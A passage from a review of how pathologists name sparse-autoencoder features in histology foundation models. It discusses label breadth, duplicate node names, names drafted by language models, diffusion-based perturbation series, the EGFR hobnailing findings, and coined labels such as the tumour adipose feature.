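A longer list of terms would help with that. In *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers*, Lazard, Bouzid and colleagues (2026) built a list of 989 terms, extracted automatically from the captions of educational pathology videos. A model trained on images and text together gives each term its own direction in the embedding space. The method then rebuilds a slide's embedding from a few of these directions, so every component has a name from the start. Anything the 989 terms cannot express is left in an unnamed remainder.

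Experiments by Lazard and colleagues also suggest that the most similar term can be a poor label for a component. When they scored every term by its similarity to each patch, many related and often irrelevant terms scored highly together. A language model compared the resulting explanations with descriptions curated by pathologists, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The similarity method averaged 0.11, compared with 0.09 for random terms. Making the terms compete to rebuild the embedding raised the score to about 0.5.

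PICASSO, ProtoMIL and CytoSAE do not describe an "uncertain" option in any of these formats. Adding one would be easy and would distinguish hesitant guesses from confident labels. Ideally, a pathologist could also choose between "I see no common pattern" and "I see one but can't name it", because the first suggests a possible problem with the node and the second a possible gap in the vocabulary.

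### Labels that are too broad, too narrow or double

One of PICASSO's labels, "cellular tumor", would fit patches from many cancers. Such a broad label is rarely false, but it does little to distinguish the node from others. Adding detail makes a label more useful but also easier to get wrong. For example, ProtoMIL has a node for "epithelial tumor cells with nuclear pleomorphism and mitotic activity". Suppose 90% of the patches that activate such a node contain epithelial tumour cells, 80% of those show pleomorphism, and 30% of those show a dividing cell. The full label would then fit only about 22% of the active patches, even if it fitted all ten in the panel.

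Pathologists also agree more on broad categories than on narrow ones. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) had four pathologists classify real and computer-generated tissue images. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.82 for coarse groups of cancers and 0.11 for subclasses. They were sorting images into cancer classes, so the numbers may not carry over to naming nodes. Agreement on node names is probably also higher for broader labels, which means a study can raise its agreement by accepting vaguer ones.

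A compound label may include something the node doesn't respond to. One ProtoMIL node has the label "mixture of tumor and lymphocytic cells". The node could respond to the combination, which would be a good single concept because pathologists often look for immune cells among tumour cells, or it could respond to tumour cells alone. Camelyon16 consists of lymph nodes, which are full of lymphocytes, so most patches at the edge of a tumour there would show both. The same uncertainty applies to "fatty tissue with lymphocytic cells", because fat surrounds lymph nodes. Testing the node on patches that contain only one of the two components would help to settle the question. If the node is active on tumour without lymphocytes, "tumor cells" is the better label.

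Another ProtoMIL label reads "epithelial tumor cells in solid fields/sheets OR tumorfields surrounded by stroma". The "OR" suggests that some patches show one pattern and some show the other, whereas an "and" would mean that each patch shows both. The node may be polysemantic, or it may represent one broad pattern that the pathologist could not put into a single phrase. Either way, the pathologist was right to record the "OR", because shortening the label to "solid tumour" would have made the node seem more uniform than the panel did.

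Compound labels also matter when someone describes tissue by combining nodes. In *Compositional and interpretable representation of histology using AI foundation models*, Zhao, Maliga and colleagues (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to embeddings from the foundation model UNI, each covering a patch about 120 micrometres wide. According to Zafeiriou and colleagues, Zhao's team combined the nodes with expert interpretation to produce spatial descriptions of tissue. In such a description, "tumour" and "lymphocytes" would ideally be two nodes, each with a simple name. If the dictionary also has a node for the mixture, a program that adds up named nodes could count the same lymphocytes twice.

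### Several nodes with the same name

PICASSO includes a heatmap of node activations in 14 types of cancer. Kim and colleagues chose the five most active nodes specific to each type, so the heatmap has at most 70 rows, one per node. It has 15 labels beside the rows, but only 12 are different. "Glandular tumor", "Tumor in cribriform pattern" and "Tumor with fibrosis" each appear twice, so at least two nodes share each of these names. Lymphocytes are a clearer example, with ten nodes according to the results section and five according to the methods section. CytoSAE also has two nodes named "blasts and granulated blasts" (blasts are immature blood cells).

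Some nodes must share a label, because there are more nodes than ordinary terms. If pathologists gave each of PICASSO's 10,000 most active nodes one of the 989 terms in Lazard and colleagues' list, each term would cover about ten nodes on average. Compound labels can separate some of these nodes, but only where pathologists can see and describe the differences.

Whether a shared label does any harm depends on how it is used. To estimate how many lymphocytes a slide contains, one can add up all the lymphocyte nodes. Explaining a single prediction requires knowing which node was active. Two "glandular tumor" nodes activate on different patches and add different columns to the embedding. They might differ in the size of the glands, the organ, the look of the nuclei or the shade of the stain. If a tumour detector relied on a node that activated mostly on one hospital's stain, the explanation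 "the model uses glandular tumour" would reassure readers without revealing that the detector depended on the stain.

Researchers should at least keep the node's number with its name, as Sun and colleagues and Dasdelen and colleagues do in their figures. The heatmap also groups nodes by the cancer in which they are most active, so a reader could distinguish a "glandular tumor" node most active in colon cancer from one most active in womb cancer. Better still, researchers could put the panels of two nodes with the same name side by side and ask a pathologist how they differ. Looking at each panel alone encourages the pathologist to describe what is typical of it, which may be what the two have in common.

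### The labour, and ways to reduce it

Two minutes per node is only a guess. It allows twelve seconds for each of ten patches, including the writing.

| Nodes to review | Number | Hours for one reader | Hours for two readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMIL, all active nodes | 74 | 2.5 | 5 |
| CytoSAE, strongly active nodes | 2,936 | 98 | 196 |
| PICASSO, more active nodes | about 10,000 | 333 | 667 |
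| SCALE, whole dictionary | 12,288 | 410 | 819 |
| PICASSO, whole dictionary | 40,960 | 1,365 | 2,731 |

The 333 hours for PICASSO amount to more than eight full working weeks, and retraining the dictionary could undo much of that work.

The most common solution is to label only the nodes that matter for some task. *SCALE* finds the node with the highest average activation in each class of slides, giving more weight to the patches that the classifier attends to most. The node for squamous lung cancer shows keratinisation, the production of the tough protein found in skin, and the one for lung adenocarcinoma shows gland formation. These are the textbook features of the two cancers, which could mean that the method works well, but a pathologist who knows which class a node came from also knows which features to expect. Hiding the class from the pathologist would remove this doubt. A high average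 also shows only that the node is active in that class, and the classifier might be using something else.

CytoSAE shows how often experts recognise what this kind of selection finds. Dasdelen and colleagues compared two genetic subtypes of acute myeloid leukaemia and picked, for each, the 50 nodes that were more active in it than in the other. Experts judged that 32 of the 50 nodes linked to the CBFB::MYH11 subtype showed a feature specific to it, but only 10 of the 50 linked to PML::RARA did. The remaining 58 nodes may reflect real differences that specialists don't know about, or incidental ones between the patients or slides. One PML::RARA node is labelled "blasts with dark nucleus, sparse erythrocytes", which partly describes a shortage of red blood cells around the blast. Dasdelen and colleagues interpret such features as a sign of anaemia.

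Researchers can also begin with a name and search for nodes that fit it. To find PICASSO's tissue-fold nodes, Kim and colleagues labelled 1,000 patches with artifacts and 1,000 clean ones by hand. They trained a simple classifier on the node activations, with an L1 penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and examined only the nodes with nonzero weights. For lymphocytes, they used 100,000 patches labelled by an existing lymphocyte detector. This method reduces thousands of panels to a short list, but the list may omit some nodes that fit the name, because the penalty tends to keep only one of two nodes that carry nearly the same information.

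### Names drafted by language models

A language model could draft every name for a pathologist to check. The medical evidence for this comes mostly from radiology so far. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* selected the 100 features with the highest monosemanticity scores in each of two dictionaries for CT and MRI images. A model called MedGemma described each feature using five varied images from its top 20, along with information such as the type of scan and the part of the body. In a separate run, MedGemma ranked five candidate descriptions for the same images.

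It put the right description first for 83 of the 100 features in one dictionary and 70 in the other, where guessing would give 20. But the wrong descriptions came from other features, so recognising a knee or an MRI scan may often have been enough to pick the right one. The test also used the same images as the naming, so it could not show whether a name held for other images. The study calls evaluation by experts a key next step.

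A harder test is whether a name predicts which new samples activate the feature. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) applied this test to a model that writes chest X-ray reports. GPT-4o drafted each description by comparing samples from the top tenth of activations with inactive ones. It used only text, because other researchers had questioned how well such models understand X-ray images. A language model then used the description to predict which samples in a new set activated the feature. *MedSAE* (2025) ran a similar test with the X-ray images themselves, and cautions that automated naming does not guarantee accuracy or clinical relevance.

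This test has a weakness that would matter in pathology, which is that it can favour names that are too broad. One common way to score it is F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of active patches that the judge picks, $FP$ the number of inactive patches picked, and $FN$ the number of active patches missed. Suppose a node responds to cribriform tumour, and the test contains 100 active patches and 100 random inactive ones, 30 of which show other kinds of tumour. With the name "tumour", the judge picks all 100 active patches and those 30, for a score of 0.87. With the correct name, "cribriform tumour", a judge who recognises cribriform glands only three times out of four picks 75 active patches and no inactive ones, for a slightly lower score of 0.86. If all 100 inactive patches showed other kinds of tumour, "tumour" would score 0.67, well below the correct name.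 Random inactive patches are therefore a poor test of a precise histological label.

Checking a draft name is quicker than writing one. At 30 seconds per node, 10,000 nodes would take about 83 hours instead of 333. But a pathologist who reads "lymphocytes" before looking at the panel may then see lymphocytes, or may accept a vague name because it isn't wrong. To measure this, researchers could have the pathologist name a random sample of nodes before seeing the drafts. They could then compare how often those names differ from the drafts with how often the pathologist corrects the drafts for the remaining nodes.

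## Subtle and ambiguous concepts

A panel works best when one pattern fills every patch, as with PICASSO's node for dense lymphocytes. Other panels are less clear because every patch contains several structures or because two nodes have similar panels. For such nodes, Kim and colleagues relied on their second stage, in which pathologists watched how generated tissue images changed as one node's activation increased.

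### What a panel leaves unresolved

If every patch in a panel shows tumour glands, stroma and lymphocytes, a pathologist can't tell which of them the node responds to. Ten more top patches would probably show the same mixture. Near misses that lack one of these features would help, but real slides may contain few of them. For example, glands of a certain shape may rarely occur without stroma around them.

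Nodes that share a name are hard to tell apart for a similar reason. Even with the two panels side by side, a pathologist has to compare twenty patches that differ in many irrelevant ways. Comparing two versions of the same patch is easier, and Kim and colleagues argue that many clinically meaningful features are easier to understand through such contrasts.

### Making a perturbation series

A series of images starts from one patch. PICASSO converts the patch's embedding into activations, adds an amount $d$ to the chosen node's activation, and leaves the others unchanged. The decoder turns the altered activations back into an embedding, and a separate network called Emb2Img generates an image from it. Larger values of $d$ produce the later images in the series.

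Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, its part of the process is easy to calculate. If $w_j$ is the decoder column of node $j$, and $e_j$ is a list with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere, then

$$W_D(c + d\,e_j) = W_D c + d\,w_j$$

The embedding therefore moves by $d$ times the node's column. In the toy example with three-number embeddings, node 1 has the column (1, 0, 1), so raising the node by 1 moves the copy from (1.9, 0.9, 2.8) to (2.9, 0.9, 3.8). This shift is the same for every starting patch, but the visible change varies because Emb2Img is not linear. The same shift might add many lymphocytes to loose stroma and barely alter a patch already full of them, so a pathologist should see series from several starting patches.

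Emb2Img is a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from images and can then generate a new image from pure noise. Its design follows Stable Diffusion 2, which generates images from text, but Emb2Img takes an embedding instead. Kim and colleagues trained it for almost six days on the patches and embeddings they had used for the dictionary. The training took 16,000 steps of 1,024 patches each and so used about 16 million patches, at most 13% of the training set. A node active on 0.1% of patches would have been active on roughly 16,000 of these, and a rarer node on far fewer.

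An embedding has 1,280 numbers, while a patch has almost 200,000 colour values, so Emb2Img has to generate much of the detail itself. The result is a plausible patch for that embedding, not a retouched copy of the original. The fair baseline is therefore Emb2Img's own picture at $d = 0$. A viewer who used the original photograph as the baseline could mistake a reconstruction error for an effect of the node. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called MoPaDi that reduces this problem. It converts the original image into a matching noise pattern and reuses that pattern for every picture in the row, which preserves more of the original detail.

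Emb2Img also exaggerates. At each step it estimates the noise twice, once with the embedding and once without, and combines the two estimates:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + 6.5\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

A factor of 1 would just use the estimate made with the embedding. The factor of 6.5 pushes the picture further towards whatever is distinctive about the embedding. This can make a subtle feature visible, but the size of the change in the picture then doesn't reliably show how much the node contributes.

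### When a node is active and what it adds

A node's top patches depend on its encoder row, while the changes in its perturbation series depend on its decoder column.

The two can differ. Node 1 in the toy example has the row (0.5, −0.5, 0.5) and the column (1, 0, 1). Its score falls as the second number of the embedding rises, but it adds nothing to that number. If the second number tracked stroma, the top patches would tend to have little stroma, and a pathologist might write "stroma-poor glands". In the series, the glands would change and the stroma would stay about the same. A real node might also be active only where lymphocytes and tumour cells mix, while its column adds just lymphocytes because other nodes already supply the tumour cells.

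Agreement between the panel and the series supports a name, but less strongly than agreement between two independent tests would. Training adjusts the row and the column together so that the column supplies what the copy would otherwise lack on patches where the node is active, so some agreement is likely even for a messy node. Disagreement is more informative because it suggests that the label should describe separately when the node is active and what it adds. The column matters more to someone checking a tumour detector that runs on embeddings, because changing the node's activation moves the detector's input along that column.

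Researchers can also feed the altered embedding back into the encoder to check that the intended node rose. Raising node 1 by 1 in the toy example passes this check, because node 1 goes from 1.9 to 2.9 and node 2 stays at 0.9. Raising node 4 by 1 fails, because the embedding becomes (2.9, −0.1, 1.8), the four scores become 2.4, −0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and TopK keeps only nodes 1 and 3. A viewer would then see a picture labeled "node 4" that was made from an embedding in which node 4 is inactive. Running the finished picture through the foundation model and the encoder would test Emb2Img as well.

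### Tumour cells, lymphocytes or both

Kim and colleagues examined the two nodes with the most influence on a classifier that detects breast cancer in lymph nodes. The panel for the most influential one shows cords and sheets of large tumour cells, with small lymphocytes scattered in the background. Because this is lymph node tissue, the panel alone doesn't show whether the lymphocytes are part of the concept. When the team raised the node's activation, the tumour cells became much denser. This supports labelling the node "Neoplastic epithelial cell" (neoplastic cells are tumour cells) and treating the lymphocytes as background.

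The panel for the next most influential node also shows both cell types, but here both increased in the series, and the tumour cells had enlarged, darker nuclei. This justifies a compound label, and Kim and colleagues call the node "Lymphocytes near the neoplastic epithelial cells". ProtoMIL's similar label, "mixture of tumor and lymphocytic cells", is based only on top patches.

Emb2Img might still have drawn both cell types because they usually appear together in its training images. The other series make this less likely, because raising the "Neoplastic epithelial cell" node mainly added tumour cells, and raising a plain lymphocyte node elsewhere in the study added lymphocytes. Emb2Img therefore seems able to increase either one. Raising all three nodes from the same starting patches would allow a cleaner comparison. Gene activity in other lymph node samples also linked the mixed node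 to B cells, a type of lymphocyte, and to possible markers of metastatic breast cancer.

### Two nodes that looked like hobnailing

The other case concerns *EGFR*, a gene whose mutations make some lung cancers treatable with drugs called tyrosine kinase inhibitors. Genetic tests for these mutations use up tissue and can take weeks. Models can predict the mutations from ordinary H&E slides, but it is unclear which visual features they use.

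Kim and colleagues trained such a model on lung adenocarcinoma and looked for its most influential nodes. The top two both showed hobnailing, in which tumour cells bulge into the open space of a gland like the heads of nails. A pathologist could reasonably have given both nodes the same name. In the panels, one node's patches had longer, more pointed bulges, which suggested a difference, and the series made it clearer.

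| | "Hobnailing" | "Tumor with elongated nuclei" |
|---|---|---|
| Top patches | Malignant glands with hobnailing | Hobnailing with tapered, pointed bulges |
| Change in the series | More tumour and stroma, including hobnailing glands | Longer, darker, higher-grade cells lining the glands |
| Correlation with *EGFR* mutation (530 patients) | 0.189 | 0.330 |
| 95% confidence interval, calculated from these figures | 0.11 to 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.40 |

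Neither correlation is likely to be due to chance, but both are modest. Squaring them shows that "Hobnailing" accounts for about 4% of the variation in mutation status and "Tumor with elongated nuclei" for about 11%. The correlations may also be too high, because the 530 patients come from the same collection that Kim and colleagues used to train the model, and the team picked these nodes because they influenced that model. A test on new patients would be fairer, and the team says in the preprint that the finding needs one.

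The node with the stronger correlation is the one whose final label doesn't mention hobnailing. If dark, elongated nuclei account for most of that correlation, "the model uses hobnailing" is a poor summary of what it learned. A series could help to settle this if the nuclei changed shape while the bulges stayed the same, but the node may well affect both.

### Whether the link to *EGFR* was new

A 2010 review, *Is the epidermal growth factor receptor status in lung cancers reflected in clinicopathologic features?*, found significant correlations between *EGFR* mutations and three features, including the hobnail cell type. It concluded that these features were good predictors of the mutations and that patients who had them might benefit from tyrosine kinase inhibitors. The preprint's abstract nevertheless calls hobnailing a "previously unrecognized biomarker" of *EGFR* mutations, and its discussion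 says that pathologists had not recognised the association.

The link had also come up in work on AI. Pao, Biggs and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting EGFR mutational status from pathology images using a real-world dataset*, trained a model on slides from 2,099 patients with lung adenocarcinoma. For each of 49 slides, pathologists reviewed the 25 patches the model weighted most and chose a cell type for each patch from a list that included "hobnail". When a slide had mostly hobnail or columnar cells, the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to predict "mutant" as "not mutant". This difference was not statistically significant, but Pao and colleagues cite an earlier report of the same association.

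Their results also show why hobnailing is a weak sign by itself. Hobnail cells were associated with predictions of "mutant" when they appeared with fibrosis and certain gland patterns, but with predictions of "not mutant" when they appeared with inflammation and some solid growth. PICASSO's "Hobnailing" node, which also includes stroma, may reflect the combination with fibrosis, although 49 slides are too few to establish that.

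So PICASSO rediscovered a known association. This is still useful because nobody gave the sparse autoencoder the word "hobnail", and if the team really did not know the literature, they did not look for the feature either. The separation of the two nodes may be new. Kim and colleagues also say that they provide the first direct visualisation of the features behind *EGFR* prediction. That is true only for generated images, because Pao and colleagues had already published real, highly weighted patches in which pathologists identified hobnail cells.

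### What can go wrong in a series

An embedding does not specify every cell, and Emb2Img fills the gaps with what it has learned about tissue. If glands in its training images nearly always have stroma around them, a node that adds only glands may produce pictures with more stroma too. This could explain the stroma in the "Hobnailing" series. Pathologists can check by starting from patches without stroma and raising other gland nodes from the same patches. If all the nodes add stroma, it probably comes from Emb2Img.

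MoPaDi has shown biases of this kind. When Žigutytė and colleagues used it to turn normal bowel lining into tumour, the share of epithelial cells was 1.57 percentage points higher in the generated patches than in real tumour patches. Some generated patches left out fine details, such as part of the thin membrane beneath the epithelium. Many also changed colour in ways that reflected differences between hospitals, so the team tested whether tissue structure or stain drove the predictions. They swapped stain colours between the original and generated patches while keeping the structure of each. For a classifier of microsatellite instability, a DNA-repair defect in some bowel cancers, edits towards instability raised the raw score by a median of 8.9. Structure contributed a median of 7.4 and stain 1.1. The separation is approximate, but the same swap could show whether a node called "glandular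 tumor" actually responds to the stain.

Large values of $d$ can produce embeddings unlike those of any real patch. PICASSO allows exactly 30 active nodes, so switching on a node that was off gives 31. Holding the other activations fixed is also unnatural, because a patch has limited space, and a real patch with many more lymphocytes would have less of something else. In a simulated treatment, Kim and colleagues raised lymphocyte nodes to as much as 10, but they do not report in the preprint's main text how often real patches reach that value.

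*SCALE* reports that raising a single node often produced unintended changes or visible artifacts. The problem may be less severe in PICASSO, which uses a different dictionary and image generator. *SCALE* avoids the problem by moving all of a patch's activations towards the average of the node's ten strongest patches. At the usual settings, the final embedding moves only about 9% of the way to that average. The pictures look better but are weaker evidence about the node, because the average includes everything that occurs in those ten patches. If they all contain stroma, the edit adds stroma whatever effect the node's own column has, so the series has much the same ambiguity as the panel.

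Turning a node down is safer because the edit starts from a real patch on which the node is strongly active, and zero is a normal value for a sparse node. When Kim and colleagues set the two most important tissue-fold nodes to zero, the folds disappeared from more than 80 of 100 generated images, as judged by manual inspection. For a subtle node, pathologists could watch its strongest patches change as the node is turned down and describe what disappears.

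Expectations can mislead the viewer too. PICASSO's pathologists saw the series only after the panels. Someone who has just written "hobnailing" will look for it in the generated images, so the series does not test the name independently. A pathologist who has seen neither the panel nor the name would test it better. Some of the series should also be shams that move the embedding the same distance in a random direction. Random directions often gave convincing patterns in the BERT experiment, and they might do so here. If pathologists describe a clear change in most of the sham series, a clear change in the real ones is weak evidence for the named concept.

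### How physicians have judged generated images

Su-In Lee, a senior researcher on PICASSO, had earlier worked on a similar approach to skin images. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues examined classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered each image until the classifier's answer changed, and dermatologists identified the medically meaningful differences. The classifiers relied both on features that dermatologists use, such as a lesion's pigment pattern, and on undesirable ones, such as the photograph's colour balance. Stanford HAI, an AI institute, suggested that the approach could readily be applied to pathology.

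MoPaDi did so. Like the skin study, it changes images in the direction that alters a classifier's answer instead of raising one node. Three board-certified pathologists viewed rows of four or five images and marked on a checklist which features they saw in the first and last images. When MoPaDi changed squamous lung cancer into adenocarcinoma, they saw glands and mucus appear and signs of keratin decrease. Some images still had squamous features, even though nearly all the generated images had changed the classifier's answer. Žigutytė and colleagues suggest that the classifier may give more weight to other features. The pathologists could notice the remaining squamous features because they compared the whole image with what they knew about the disease.

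The checklist made the answers easy to compare, but it also prompted raters to look for the listed features. The published percentages count a feature as present if at least one rater marked it. If each of three raters wrongly marks an absent feature 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one will do so 27% of the time. The same rule applied to the first and last images, so large differences between them are still informative, but small ones may not be.

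The study also tested how realistic the images looked. Three pathologists and a trainee each judged 150 real and 150 generated patches without knowing which were which, and they mistook 41.7% of the generated ones for real. Guessing would have given about 50%, so the images were often convincing but could sometimes be told apart from real ones. Realism matters because obvious flaws would distract a pathologist, but a realistic series can still be inaccurate, for example if it shows stroma only because the generator tends to add it.

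*SCALE* provides the most direct comparison with raising a single node. In a blinded review of 30 cases, two of six board-certified pathologists judged each case. In 55 of the 60 judgements, they rated *SCALE*'s image as more plausible than both alternatives, one of which was single-node steering. They never rated either alternative as more plausible than the other two images. This suggests that names based on single-node series may be unreliable, because strange images are hard to interpret.

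The same pathologists compared each edited image with its original and chose the one that better matched the intended class. They picked the edited image in 58 of 60 judgements. This was a fairly easy test, since they were told the class and any visible shift towards it would have been enough. The result shows that the edits went in the intended direction, but the pathologists did not have to work out an unknown concept from the images.

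PICASSO's pathologists faced that harder task, and none of these studies measured how well people do it. A direct test would give one group of pathologists only the panels and another the panels plus the series. Both groups would name the same nodes, and other pathologists would then use the names to predict which new patches activate each node and what disappears when it is turned off. If the series help, predictions based on the second group's names should be more accurate, especially for nodes that look alike.

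## When pathology has no established name for the pattern

The pattern in PICASSO's two *EGFR* nodes already had a name, hobnailing, so anyone who doubted the finding could look up earlier work on it. Other panels may be just as coherent but match no standard term. A pathologist can then leave the node unnamed, use the nearest existing term, or write a new description.

### How the choice changes the results

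Leaving the node unnamed is cautious, but if the node turns out to drive a prediction, nobody can say what it represents. Using the nearest standard term avoids this problem, but readers will then assume that everything known about the term applies to the node. A new description can be more accurate, but a pathologist can make a long description fit almost any panel, and other people won't know what it excludes.

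The choice also affects the share of nodes that a study reports as "interpretable." Suppose a pathologist reviews 100 nodes. Sixty fit a standard term, 20 are coherent but have no term, and 20 show no common pattern.

| Treatment of the 20 coherent nodes without a term | Reported share of interpretable nodes |
|---|---|
| Left unnamed and counted as failures | 60% |
| Left unnamed and dropped from the total | 75% (60 of 80) |
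| Given the nearest standard term | 80% |
| Given a new description | 80% or more |

The last figure could be higher because people who are free to invent descriptions can also find them for some incoherent panels. If they did so at the 14% rate found for random sets in the BERT experiment, about three of the 20 incoherent panels would also get a description, bringing the total to 83%.

The dictionary is the same in all four rows, so studies should report the three groups separately. Sun and colleagues do not explain how they treated coherent nodes without a standard term, so ProtoMIL's 75% and 86% are hard to compare with other studies' figures.

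Giving every new pattern the nearest existing name also makes a model seem to have rediscovered textbook pathology. Coining a name can instead make a known pattern seem new, if the pathologist did not know the existing term.

### Two early cases from 2019

Pathologists described machine-found patterns before researchers applied sparse autoencoders to pathology models. In *Automated acquisition of explainable knowledge from unannotated histopathology images*, Yamamoto, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2019) took slides of removed prostates that no pathologist had marked and reduced them to 100 features by compressing patches with a neural network and clustering them. The features predicted better than the Gleason score whether a patient's PSA would rise again within a year. Their AUC was 0.82, compared with 0.74 for the Gleason score and 0.5 for guessing. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a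 patient who relapsed above one who did not.

An expert pathologist, who was also an author, then described representative patches. Of the ten from patients whose cancer returned, eight had Gleason pattern 4 or 5, one had dense stroma and one had bleeding. Of the ten from the other patients, eight had loose stroma without cancer cells. Pathologists do not usually assess stroma outside the cancer in prostate samples, so this was potentially a new finding. But the pathologist thought the loose stroma suggested the normal outer zone of the prostate, so these features may partly measure how much healthy tissue a slide contains.

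Yamamoto and colleagues repeated the predictions on 95 patients from two other hospitals and got similar results. This supports the features as the computer calculates them, but it doesn't test the descriptions. The paper reports no experiment in which other pathologists sorted new patches into "dense" and "loose" stroma.

Courtiol, Maussion and colleagues (2019) developed MesoNet, which predicts survival from slides of mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. The regions that contributed to its predictions were mainly in the stroma, and the team associated them with inflammation, "cellular diversity" and vacuolization (bubble-like spaces in cells). Inflammation is a routine finding, but "cellular diversity" is much vaguer, so another pathologist would need examples or a threshold to apply it consistently.

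### The tumour adipose feature

The clearest example is a pattern in bowel cancer that pathologists first described and then learned to score. *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a model trained on slides from 3,652 patients in Graz, Austria. All had stage II or III cancer, meaning it had grown deep into the bowel wall or reached nearby lymph nodes but had not spread to distant organs. The model predicted death from the cancer within five years with an AUC of 0.70 in one validation set of 1,239 patients and 0.69 in another of 738. Nine standard clinical features, such as tumour grade and lymph node involvement, explained only 18% of the variance in its risk scores.

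To find out what accounted for the rest, the team used a separate network that other researchers had trained to measure the similarity of everyday photographs. This network produced embeddings for 100,000 tumour patches, each about half a millimetre wide, and an algorithm used the embeddings to sort the patches into 200 clusters. The team then calculated what share of each patient's tumour patches fell into each cluster. These shares accounted for 73% of the variance in risk scores in the first validation set and 80% in the second. The ten most useful clusters alone accounted for 57% and 61%.

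For each of those ten clusters, two pathologists (three, according to the results section) independently reviewed the 15 patches closest to the cluster's centre, each from a different patient. They did not know the model's predictions or the patients' outcomes. They used a structured form to rate the amounts of tumour, stroma, fat and immune cells, grade the tumour, and add a description in their own words. One of the ten clusters turned out to consist of out-of-focus regions.

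Cluster 72 showed small clumps of moderately to poorly differentiated tumour cells (cells that have lost much of their resemblance to normal bowel lining) next to a lot of fat. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next highest cluster and 1.03 for patches in which pathologists had marked cancer invading small vessels, a known danger sign. Each term in the description is standard, but the combination had no established name, and Wulczyn and colleagues named it the tumour adipose feature (TAF).

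The nearest standard term, "T3", would have been misleading. It is the category for a tumour that has grown through the bowel's muscle layer into the tissue beyond, which often contains fat. Using it would have suggested that the model had only learned to measure depth of invasion, but the amount of TAF still predicted survival among T3 tumours alone.

### Teaching the pattern to readers

Wulczyn and colleagues then tested whether people could recognise TAF. Five readers, two of them anatomic pathologists, studied 50 patches from the cluster. Half were the most typical and half were random, which gave some idea of how varied the cluster was. The readers practised on 50 more patches and saw the correct answers afterwards. The test consisted of 200 new patches, 100 drawn at random from the cluster and 100 from other tumour regions.

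The two pathologists agreed with the clustering algorithm on 87.0% and 90.5% of the patches, and the other three readers on 90.0%, 93.0% and 95.5%. Guessing would have given about 50%. The team kept patches that looked wrong to a pathologist, so the readers had to match the cluster as the algorithm had formed it.

All five readers were authors of the paper, however, and half of the test patches showed TAF, which is probably far more than on a typical slide. Suppose only 50 of 1,000 patches show TAF, and a reader correctly classifies 90% of the patches with TAF and 90% of those without it. The reader would correctly mark 45 patches as TAF and wrongly mark 95, so about two-thirds of the marked patches would be mistakes.

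L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, in *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (2023), had pathologists apply the name TAF to whole cases from another hospital. Two gastrointestinal pathologists in Monza, Italy, who had not worked on the 2021 paper, studied the published examples and practised together on local cases. They then examined glass slides from 258 patients under ordinary microscopes, without knowing the patients' outcomes, and independently graded TAF as absent, unifocal (in one place), multifocal (in several) or widespread.

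They chose the same grade out of four in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90% of cases, with a kappa of 0.69. After they settled their disagreements, 120 patients had at least some TAF, including 63 with widespread TAF.

The next table shows how TAF related to survival after adjustment for cancer stage. A hazard ratio of 1.87 means the risk of death at any given time was 87% higher than in the comparison group.

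| TAF grade | Compared with | Hazard ratio, death from any cause (95% interval) | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multifocal or widespread | Absent or unifocal | 1.55 (1.07–2.25) | 1.86 (0.95–3.62) |
| Unifocal | Absent | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Multifocal | Absent | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | Absent | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

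L'Imperio and colleagues planned the first comparison as their main analysis. It was statistically significant for death from any cause but not for death from the cancer, and there were only 36 cancer deaths. The paper describes the association as quantity-dependent, but the estimates look more like a threshold, because only widespread TAF was clearly associated with higher risk. Widespread TAF remained significant after further adjustment for age, tumour grade and other features, though only just for death from the cancer (p = 0.047).

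These studies suggest a test for any coined label. People who did not coin it should be able to apply it to new slides, and their answers should match what the algorithm found. TAF has met each condition, but in different studies. In the 2021 study, the readers' answers matched the cluster, but the readers belonged to the team that named it. In Monza, the readers were new, but L'Imperio and colleagues compared their grades with survival, not with the cluster. A label can predict survival well even if it describes its cluster poorly.

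### Touching fat or just close to it

Passing such a test would not show that readers and the algorithm use the same visual criteria. For TAF, there is direct evidence that the criteria can differ. In the year Wulczyn and colleagues published TAF, a group of pathologists described a similar pattern they had found by eye and called it SARIFA (Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas). To count as SARIFA, a tumour gland or at least five tumour cells must touch fat cells directly, with no scar-like stroma or inflammation in between. According to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*, the group chose five because pathologists already call clumps of up to four cells "tumour budding".

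Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked the published TAF patches against this definition. All 25 patches closest to the cluster's centre met it, but only 16 of the 25 random ones did. Of the 100 TAF patches in the readers' test, 63 met it. In the others, a strip of stroma often separated the tumour from the fat, or only mucus touched the fat. Some patches contained no tumour next to the fat, just immune cells or nerve clusters that resembled cancer.

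This is a real example of the problem with typical patches. A pathologist who saw only the 25 central patches could reasonably have named the cluster "tumour touching fat", but more than a third of the random patches were misfits. If the central patches had been a random sample, the upper bound on the share of misfits would have been 11%.

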